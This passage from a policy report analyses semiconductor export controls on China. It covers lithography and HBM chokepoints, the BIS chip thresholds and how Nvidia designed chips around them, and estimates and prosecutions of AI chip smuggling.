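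The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). They are called "immersion" machines because they have a film of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35. With k at 0.3, their smallest half-pitch is about 43 nanometres. A standard EUV machine uses light of 13.5 nanometres and has an NA of 0.33, so its smallest half-pitch at the same k is about 12 nanometres.

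A chipmaker without EUV can still print finer lines by splitting one layer into several exposures, each slightly offset from the last. Each extra exposure takes more machine time and risks misaligning the pattern and ruining chips. In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, an interview study by a former policy lead at the UK AI Security Institute, Dylan gives "7 nm" as the practical limit for immersion DUV and assigns processes of "5 nm" and below to EUV. These names label generations of technology and no longer match any dimension on the chip.

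EUV light is hard to produce and steer. The machine's source fires a laser twice at a droplet of tin, heats it to about 220,000 °C, and repeats this 50,000 times a second. Trumpf in Germany makes the laser, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, builds the source, which has more than 450,000 components. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the beam has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors. Only Zeiss makes these mirrors, each of which has hundreds of layers a few nanometres thick.

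Even these mirrors lose about 30 per cent of the light at each reflection. The light reflects roughly eleven times between source and wafer, which leaves about 2 per cent of it (0.7¹¹). A weak source therefore slows the machine, which makes the chips more expensive.

ASML delivered its first EUV test machines in 2006, but chipmakers began mass production with EUV only in 2018 and 2019. ASML had American patents, money from Intel and willing suppliers, whereas a Chinese developer has to replace the suppliers as well. But the Chinese developer knows that the method works and can hire engineers who have done it before. Some of the skill is still hard to transfer. Dylan gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle of the light source, which technicians can learn only from experience. Canon has long worked on an alternative to EUV that stamps the pattern into the wafer, but it has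 not found a stamp that stays sharp for long enough.

### Why HBM is hard to copy

An AI processor can multiply numbers much faster than ordinary memory can deliver them. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows this gap by sending data through thousands of very short parallel connections. Manufacturers grind memory chips thinner than a sheet of paper, stack eight, twelve or more of them, and link them through tiny metal-filled holes.

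One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 97 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, a twelve-layer stack works 69 per cent of the time (0.97¹²). At 90 per cent per layer, it works only 28 per cent of the time, so a manufacturer that is slightly worse at each layer produces less than half as many working stacks.

Reported yields are close to these numbers. SK hynix gets about 70 per cent on HBM3E, a recent generation, and CXMT, China's largest maker of working memory (DRAM), gets 20 to 30 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). The match is partly luck, because real yields also depend on stack height and how many faults the maker can repair. Heat is the other difficulty, since the inner chips can lose it only through their neighbours. Even companies that can buy HBM freely have had trouble with twelve-layer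 stacks.

CXMT already mass-produces the memory chips that go into an HBM stack, and no step in the process depends on a single machine that it cannot buy. It mainly needs to make fewer manufacturing errors, which usually comes with practice, so the table gives HBM a shorter replacement time than EUV.

### What China could make in late 2026

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Eric Xu, one of the company's chairmen, claims that they now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, but Huawei has published no sales figures to support this. He has also said that each chip is less powerful than the imported ones and that Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. These admissions are easier to believe because they go against the company's interests.

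Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ by a factor of four. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) reports that the Chinese news site Guancha counted 812,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in 2025, a fifth of the Chinese market. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. Old stock probably explains part of the gap. Before 2025, intermediaries ordered processors from TSMC that ended up with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, estimated the total at more than two million bare chips. Huawei could package and sell these later, so its shipments don't reliably indicate how many chips China can fabricate.

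The market researcher TrendForce expects Chinese accelerators to take nearly 90 per cent of sales in China in 2026, up from 45 per cent, and shipments of high-end Chinese chips to grow by more than 83 per cent. If both forecasts count the same units, total sales would fall to about 92 per cent of the previous year's level (1.83 × 45 / 90). China would be replacing most of the Nvidia chips it no longer buys, but with weaker ones. The calculation leaves out smuggled chips.

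SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, fabricates Huawei's processors. In December 2025 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found that SMIC had made a new Huawei phone processor on a process called N+3, which is finer than SMIC's 7 nm process but clearly coarser than the 5 nm process that TSMC introduced in 2020. Neither SMIC nor Huawei publishes yields, but the Financial Times reported in February 2025 that about 40 per cent of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips were usable, twice the share of a year earlier. That estimate is old and applies to the 7 nm process, so the yield on N+3 remains unknown. Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031, according to the Vietnamese article *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it is on course.

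China's three largest contract chipmakers had 8.5 per cent of the overall world market in the second quarter of 2026, down from about 9.7 per cent in 2022, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸三大晶圓代工廠第2季合計市占率8.5% 低於去年水準* (2026). They have built a lot of capacity for older processes, while most of the market's growth has been in advanced ones.

In ordinary memory, by contrast, China has caught up fast. China's CXMT had 9 per cent of world DRAM revenue in the third quarter, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). But no Chinese company yet makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in volume. CXMT has sent HBM3E samples to Chinese chip designers, but in tests the samples performed more like SK hynix's previous generation. CXMT plans limited production by the end of 2026. Huawei sells accelerators with what it calls its own HBM and will not name the manufacturer.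 Much of this information comes from anonymous reports.

Rising chip prices support the view that HBM is scarce in China. Chinese chip companies raised their prices by 20 to 50 per cent within two months in 2026, and Huawei's Ascend 950DT card now costs more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Reuters reporting in CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). One Reuters source said that Chinese firms still buy foreign HBM on the grey market at a premium. Export controls are only part of the reason for the scarcity, because HBM is in short supply worldwide.

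China is further along in DUV lithography than in EUV. Li (2026), in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, reports that China has started to produce its own immersion DUV machines for limited commercial use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built an EUV prototype, partly by copying ASML parts. It produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's goal was working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, also cite assessments that China will have a working EUV machine no earlier than 2030.

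In autumn 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair, without switching it on. The company claims an output of 15 watts and 90 per cent Chinese components. According to The Vanguard USA's *Langdao Silex claims a 15W EUV source, far below ASML's*, ASML introduced sources of about 250 watts for mass production in 2018 and 2019, and it measures power further along the beam, after some of the light has been lost. The real gap is therefore wider than 15 to 250 watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts the system three to five years from mass production, and a light source is only one part of a lithography machine.

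### Which steps are chokepoints for China

EUV lithography meets all four conditions. Every company that mass-produces chips at TSMC's 5 nm level or better uses it, the Dutch government can refuse export licences, and China will have no substitute before about 2030. Maintaining the ban also costs little, because ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China and has no existing EUV sales there to lose.

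High-bandwidth memory (HBM) also meets the conditions for a chokepoint, though perhaps not for long. Training chips such as Huawei's need it, three companies make nearly all of it, and those companies can sell everything they produce elsewhere. But some buyers get around the export controls through the grey market, and the Chinese memory maker CXMT may have a usable product in volume within a few years.

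Fabrication is a chokepoint for the newest processes. TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm lines are full, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), so TSMC loses little by turning Chinese orders away. SMIC is an expensive substitute for TSMC at 7 nm. Immersion DUV machines, which SMIC relies on, are a weaker chokepoint than EUV machines, since China already owns many of them and has begun to make its own.

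Substitutes exist for the remaining steps in the supply chain. The United States restricted exports of chip design software in 2025 and lifted the restrictions that July. Cutting off this software would take effect slowly because installed copies keep working and software is easy to copy. Chinese firms also design their own accelerators and assemble their own servers.

Advanced packaging also fails, despite its score of 8,100, because losing TSMC's packaging makes little further difference to a country that has already lost access to TSMC's wafers. TSMC dominates packaging largely because it packages the processors it fabricates, and Chinese companies package Huawei's processors in China. Akimitsu argues that a high score for such a narrow step reflects a genuine bottleneck, and for most of the world it does.

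A supply chain can have a chokepoint without being linear if every available route to a necessary product includes the same input. Every route to a 3 nm chip currently includes an EUV machine, even though the chip industry is a network. Zeiss supplies ASML, ASML supplies TSMC and the Korean memory makers, and ASML's own machines contain chips that engineers designed with American software. Pham and Scholten compare this network to a Roman formation of interlocked shields. The steps are complements, so one cannot replace another. The network matters more for the country imposing the controls, which may itself depend on a step that another country controls.

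The argument about necessity is stronger. China needs computing power, which it can get without 3 nm chips, though less efficiently. Huawei links very large numbers of weaker chips into clusters, and some inference chips use ordinary memory. A chokepoint on advanced chips therefore makes AI more expensive but not impossible.

Making AI chips without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography can take many more wafers. Suppose a chip does a third of the work of a foreign rival of the same size, and its factory has half the yield. Matching the rival's output then takes three times as many finished chips and six times as many wafers. Because each finished chip needs memory, a country that works around the lack of EUV also needs more high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

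### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is highly concentrated.

A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide because it draws as much power as a town and needs substations and cooling plant, though nobody can tell from outside what it is computing. Dylan puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year, few enough for governments to track nearly all of them. Small numbers of chips are harder to track, since a few hundred fit into a small van.

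AI chips are excludable because they are physical objects. A chip can be in only one data centre at a time, and a seller can refuse to deliver it. Exclusion is harder after delivery, since the seller can rarely get the chip back. It is also harder when the chip's owner rents out computing time, because keeping someone from using the chip then depends on what the owner checks.

Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time gives an upper limit on the operations they performed, and a regulator can write a threshold in these terms. It is harder to determine what those operations achieve, because better training methods get more out of the same number, and a chip with too little memory spends much of its time waiting for data. The number of chips can also be uncertain, since estimates of Huawei's output for a single year run from 200,000 to 812,000.

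Concentration is the best supported of the four, at least for EUV, HBM and advanced fabrication, although the few companies that dominate supply are not all in one country. It is also the one that export controls can erode, since a country that cannot buy the technology has a strong reason to build its own. The other three depend mostly on the physical nature of chips and would still hold if China made its own, though China would then be the country able to measure those chips and exclude others from using them.

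### Who can close them

ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and the two largest HBM makers are South Korean. The United States applies its export controls to their products through the foreign direct product rules, but the talks over immersion DUV machines show the limits of this approach.

The Netherlands had kept EUV machines out of China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own exports of chipmaking equipment and asked its allies to follow. President Biden brought up immersion machines with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. In June the Dutch issued a rule covering ASML's most precise immersion models, but licences allowed deliveries to continue until January 2024.

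Chinese buyers used the time to buy more machines from ASML, which reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and another 16 in November. China's share of ASML's immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023 and 70 per cent in 2024.

US export controls normally don't cover foreign goods with only a small proportion of American content. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cut that proportion to zero for some older immersion lithography machines going to advanced Chinese factories, so a single American part was enough to bring one of these Dutch machines under US law. The Dutch government revoked some export licences in January 2024 and adopted matching controls that September, which returned the licensing decisions to the Netherlands.

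Dylan interviewed former officials from both governments to find out whether ASML had given the Dutch bargaining power. The delays suggest that it had, but none of the Americans cited fear of Dutch retaliation. One called the foreign direct product rule a "pistol on the table", and others explained the delay in using it mainly by the value of the alliance. Their accounts deserve some caution, because former officials may well prefer to remember restraint as a choice. The supply chain supports them, though, because ASML could not build an EUV system without Cymer's light source from San Diego. A Dutch threat to withhold such machines would therefore have put ASML's own business at risk.

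Japan's cooperation mattered because Nikon is the only maker of immersion machines besides the Dutch company ASML, so a Dutch ban alone would have sent Chinese customers to Nikon. Japanese companies also supply most of the light-sensitive coatings, and Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the equipment that applies them for EUV. Japan worried, among other things, that China would cut off minerals that Japanese carmakers need. It agreed to act in early 2023 and from July required licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, without naming China in the rule. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rules to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands because both countries had comparable controls.

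Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own export control list in June 2025. In South Korea, by contrast, the HBM ban applies to Samsung and SK hynix through American law. Both companies run some of their largest factories in China, so they are exposed to pressure from Beijing as well as Washington.

The United States can therefore usually get its way, but not quickly. The Netherlands took nearly two years to align fully after the first US request, and in that time China bought many of the machines that SMIC needs to make advanced chips without EUV.

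## How a rule decides which chips are controlled

BIS defines controlled chips by numerical thresholds, which a clerk can check against a manufacturer's specifications. If the rule covered "chips useful for advanced AI", exporters and customs officers would have to argue over every product. Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to fall just short of the thresholds, and BIS has changed its controls in response.

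### Two scores and four tests

The main score, total processing performance (TPP), is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) document *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the example of a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which scores 4,800. A chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers gets the same score. Many AI chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long, so the score stays roughly the same whichever speed the manufacturer advertises. If a chip's scores at different bit lengths differ, the highest counts. BIS disregards the faster speeds that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

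The second score, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the die (the bare piece of silicon) in square millimetres. BIS counts only the area of logic dies with non-planar transistors, so a designer cannot lower the score by adding silicon with older, planar transistors.

A data-centre chip falls under ECCN 3A090 if it passes any one of these tests:

| Test | Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
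|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 2 | 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3 | 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 4 | 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Paragraph b covers weaker chips. Exporters can ship some of them under a licence exception after notifying BIS. Chips for uses such as gaming are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. BIS set these numbers in October 2023, and law firms' summaries of the November 2026 rule report no change to them.

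Nvidia's H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 15,832 / 814, or about 19.4. Each score is more than three times its limit in paragraph a. The H200 has the H100's processor with more and faster memory, so it has the same scores.

The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after October 2023, has a die of the same size with much of its arithmetic capacity disabled. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It is therefore 32 points below the TPP threshold in the third test and 0.3 below the density threshold in the fourth.

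The thresholds explain the seemingly wasteful combination of a huge die and so little performance. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 escapes the fourth test only if its density is below 3.2, which requires at least 750 square millimetres of silicon. Above 2,400, the density must be below 1.6, which requires at least 1,500 square millimetres. A lithography machine can expose only about 858 square millimetres at once, so in practice an uncontrolled data-centre chip with a single die cannot exceed a TPP of 2,400.

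### Link speed and the A800 and H800

In October 2022 BIS had used different conditions. It controlled a chip only if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

Link speed was a sensible measure because chips training a model together sit idle when the links between them are slow. Gaming cards do a lot of arithmetic but have slow links, so the second condition also exempted most of them.

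A chip that failed either condition was not controlled. Nvidia's A100 had a TPP of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia cut the links to 400, kept the TPP the same and named the chip the A800. It did the same to the H100, whose links run at 900, to make the H800. Chinese companies could then buy without a licence a chip with the full TPP of an H100.

Good engineers could reduce the effect of slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and arranged the calculations so that the chips kept computing while data was in transit.

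In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped link speed and began controlling chips with either high TPP or high density. It added density to stop buyers from getting the same power from more, smaller chips, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023). If a designer cut an H100 into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of 3,958, below the 4,800 threshold, but its density would still be 19.4 because its area would also be a quarter of the original.

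The table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's chips, including some that came out after the first version had gone.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2022 conditions | 2023 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2.0 | Free | Controlled |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 3.35 | Controlled | Controlled |
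| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 | 3.35 | Free | Controlled |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 | 4.8 | Controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4.0 | Free | Free |

### The H20 and memory bandwidth

The H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's TPP, but it reads its memory faster. This helps when a model is generating an answer, because the chip often spends more time fetching the model's weights than calculating with them.

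A model with 70 billion one-byte weights fits on a single H20 or H100. To produce the next piece of text for one user, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and perform about 140 billion operations. The reading takes 17.5 milliseconds on the H20 and 20.9 milliseconds on the H100. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100. If a chip does both at once, the H20 produces about 57 pieces a second and the H100 about 48.

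The H20's advantage shrinks when many people use the model at once, because the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all their requests. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous requests on the H20 and nearly 300 on the H100. In practice the difference is smaller, because the chip also has to store and reread a separate record of each conversation, and the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80. In training, a chip processes thousands of pieces of text each time it reads the weights, so arithmetic is usually the limit and the H100 is much faster.

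BIS had a separate test for memory. Paragraph c of 3A090 controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that transfers more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, but it excludes memory already packaged with a processor whose main function is processing. In early 2025 a Chinese company therefore needed a licence to buy advanced HBM stacks, but not to buy an H20 with 96 gigabytes of HBM inside.

The government closed this gap in April 2025 with a letter telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20, or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. A few months later, the government agreed to license some sales. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added memory to a published rule. A chip now qualifies for case-by-case review for China only if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes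 a second. The H200 is well below both limits, while AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919 according to The National Law Review, is just below the TPP limit. The tests for whether a chip falls under paragraphs a and b still do not include memory.

### Do fixed thresholds decay?

Critics argue that any fixed threshold becomes less useful over time, because chips improve, buyers can combine weaker ones, and developers learn to build useful models with less computation. These trends do not all have the same effect on a threshold.

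As chips improve, a fixed threshold becomes stricter relative to the best of them. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so the H20, which has 15 per cent of an H100's TPP, has only about 4 per cent of a B300's. But ordinary products eventually exceed the threshold too. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already exceeded the threshold of 4,800. BIS then has to restrict goods it does not much care about or raise the threshold.

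Combining chips is a more direct way around the rule. Seven H20s have slightly more TPP than one H100, and because BIS no longer measures link speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full link speed. None of the four tests applies below a TPP of 1,600, however dense the chip, so ten small chips at 1,590 each would also match an H100's TPP.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, a developer whose chips were 6.7 times slower could match the results of today's training runs about 22 months from now, with the same number of chips and the same training time.

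Gupta and Reddie (2026) go further, arguing in *The LLM Mirage* that the amount of compute is a poor measure of danger. They say that once a measure becomes a target, companies find ways to meet it that weaken its connection to the original concern. They note that Ukraine's armed forces run small models on Nvidia Jetson Orin modules about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, and that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the rules.

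The DeepSeek example is weaker than it looks, because the company used H800s, which complied only because of the link-speed condition and are far above today's limits. It is better evidence that link speed was the wrong second condition for BIS to choose in 2022. The Ukrainian example is harder to answer. BIS justifies its controls partly by military uses, but a limit on data-centre chips can only affect work that needs a lot of computation, and no practical limit would keep small models out of drones.

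Defenders of thresholds can reply that a limit only has to make that work more expensive. Seven H20s draw about 2,800 watts at full load, four times as much as one H100, and the buyer also needs more servers, networking and memory. Better training methods help the leading developers too, so a rival that matches today's models in 22 months may still be behind them. Neither point settles how much the extra cost slows a rival in practice.

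They can also reply that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is free to change the numbers, and it has long done so. Exporters had to give notice of sales to countries such as China if a computer exceeded a set speed, which the US government raised from 2,000 to 190,000 million theoretical operations a second between 1998 and 2002. BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) then replaced the unit, following an agreement among members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls.

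Revisions to the rule come late, and a new threshold does not affect chips already delivered. Chinese companies had about a year to buy A800s and H800s before the rule changed. Revision can also loosen a control as easily as tighten it. When BIS opened the way for H200 sales to China in January 2026, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (BIS, *News and Updates*, 2026). The H200's TPP is more than three times the control threshold. Gupta and Reddie argue that because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, it had no fixed standard of evidence to meet before relaxing the rules.

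### The presumption for foundries

All these scores depend on honest information about the chip. A contract factory, or foundry, receives a layout from its customer and may never see the finished product. The customer may also be a front for someone else, as with the TSMC processors that reached Huawei.

In January 2025 BIS responded with a presumption. A foundry, or a company that packages and tests chips for others, must assume that any logic chip made on a "16/14 nm" process or finer is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. As ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains, the data-centre part matters because chips for other uses are exempt below a TPP of 4,800. The original rule gave foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

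1. An "approved" or "authorized" designer states the chip's TPP and density. BIS lists the approved designers by name. Authorized designers have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, have no parent in Macau or Group D:5, and agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Group D:5, and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.
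3. A packaging company on an approved list confirms the same thing.

Transistor count is a convenient measure because a foundry can estimate the maximum from the die's area and the process, without relying on the customer's word. But it is only a rough guide to performance. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a chip with 29 billion and the same performance per transistor would have a TPP of about 5,700, above the limit of 4,800.

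According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), the November 2026 rule aims to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in South-East Asia to order AI chips that stay below the transistor limit. The rule removes the second and third routes, leaving only the first, for designers that are located, or have their ultimate parent, in country groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. A separate provision requires a licence, whatever the destination, for 3A090.a chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorized.

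The new rule also affects companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot be authorized, so they face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. Designers that qualify as authorized must apply for approved status by 31 December 2026, a deadline BIS extended in April, according to the Federal Register. After that date, applicants keep their authorized status for only 180 days.

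Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean. Small designers reportedly relied most on the transistor count, but a Malaysian start-up with a modest camera chip on a 12 nm process can no longer use it. Unless BIS approves the start-up as a designer, its foundry has to treat the chip as an AI processor and apply for a licence, even if the chip's TPP is far below 1,600.

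## Chip smuggling and checking where chips are

Chips are harder to track than ships passing through a strait because they can change hands in any warehouse in the world for as long as they work. Even if the threshold for controlling chips were perfect, BIS would still have to find out where the chips went.

Diversion usually begins with an ordinary sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) explains that a distributor or shell company typically imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, sends them on to China and disappears. The end user named in the paperwork never keeps the chips. A shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000. Until November 2026, most buyers in Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence, so BIS did not have to review these sales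 beforehand.

Dealers inside China can sell these chips fairly openly because it is legal there. C4ADS (2024), a research group that investigates illicit trade, searched more than 100,000 public procurement documents and identified 12 Chinese state-affiliated bodies that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Several of these bodies were on the Entity List for supporting China's military.

### How many chips leak

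Researchers cannot count smuggled chips directly, so they extrapolate from the ones that are discovered. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. At the median estimate, smuggled chips supplied 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40 per cent.

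The CNAS model multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Reporters had found dozens of dealers, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150. For yearly sales per dealer, it uses a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips. A middle guess of 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each gives 120,000 chips, close to the published median, but the high ends of both ranges give a total more than 200 times that of the low ends.

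Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers 2024 and 2025 and estimates the total in two ways. Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI, counts chips in H100-equivalents, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about two and a half H100s.

1. On the export side, Epoch lists the publicly alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduces this for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have reached China, then scales it up for smuggling that nobody has noticed. Its median guess is that a quarter comes to light. The result is about 530,000.
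2. On the Chinese side, Epoch repeats the CNAS multiplication with newer figures and adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gives about 700,000.

The estimate in the last row of the table combines the two. The middle row is by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, as reported by Epoch.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | about 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
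| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and half of Epoch's method also comes from CNAS. In the other half, two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly nine tenths of the alleged total. That half also depends on a guess at the detection rate, the share of smuggling that comes to light, which Epoch based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. The same cases imply eight times as much smuggling at a detection rate of 10 per cent as at 80 per cent.

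Even so, smuggled chips make up a large share of China's AI compute. Epoch's figures imply that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 from legal imports and its own factories. Adding an estimated 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents makes the smuggled share 35 per cent, or between 19 and 57 per cent across the range of the estimate. The same 660,000 is only about 3 per cent of the world's stock of AI chips, so smuggling that barely affects Nvidia's sales can still matter a great deal to China.

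In October 2026 Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found by authorities and the press was "insignificant" beside the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). That is fair for the small quantities that courts have established, but the quantities that prosecutors and reporters allege are hard to call insignificant, because they come to roughly a quarter of China's legal and domestic supply.

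Legal sales can exceed smuggling when Washington allows them. China imported H20s worth about 220,000 H100-equivalents before the April 2025 restriction. According to the legal site Lawfare, the January 2026 rule on the H200 could let in nearly 900,000 chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Each H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so that allowance is larger than Epoch's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. However, Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s to China. None of the three estimates covers 2026, and Epoch is unsure whether smuggling has risen or fallen since 2025.

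### Cases in court

The best-documented case is fairly small. Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, according to the Justice Department's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors estimated that about $50 million worth reached China, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. Epoch takes a figure of 1,776 chips from the plea deal, and $50 million for that many would be about $28,000 each, a plausible price for an H100. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) quotes the US attorney as saying that more than $50 million in wire transfers traced back to China.

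The Super Micro case is far larger and only partly settled. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, pleaded not guilty, and his trial was due to begin on 2 November. The third defendant is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

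The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers that an intermediary in South-East Asia bought. The indictment says that most of them went on to China, but it gives a figure only for a few weeks in the spring of 2025, when $510 million worth did. Epoch therefore assumes that between half and all of the total was diverted.

In a third case, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company near Los Angeles, in October 2026. The indictment alleges that he sent more than $300 million worth of hardware to China while telling manufacturers that the buyers were in Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). One order was for 27 servers with H100 chips, at about $7.6 million. No court has tested these allegations.

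Prison sentences so far are a poor guide to the penalty a large smuggler would face. In June 2026 a California court sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips (Clough 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*).

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and Nvidia customer, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors worth at least $4.6 billion between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for.

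Some of the missing chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia did not visit, so a gap in the inventory does not show that chips went to China. In Epoch's model, the number of diverted chips can therefore be as low as zero. The United States has opened a criminal investigation into suspected smuggling, and Megaspeed says it complies with export law and will cooperate.

According to Infobae, the New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's inquiry moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. This does not show that the contact affected the inquiry. On 3 December 2026, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the company's compliance, and Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying about what he knew about chip diversion.

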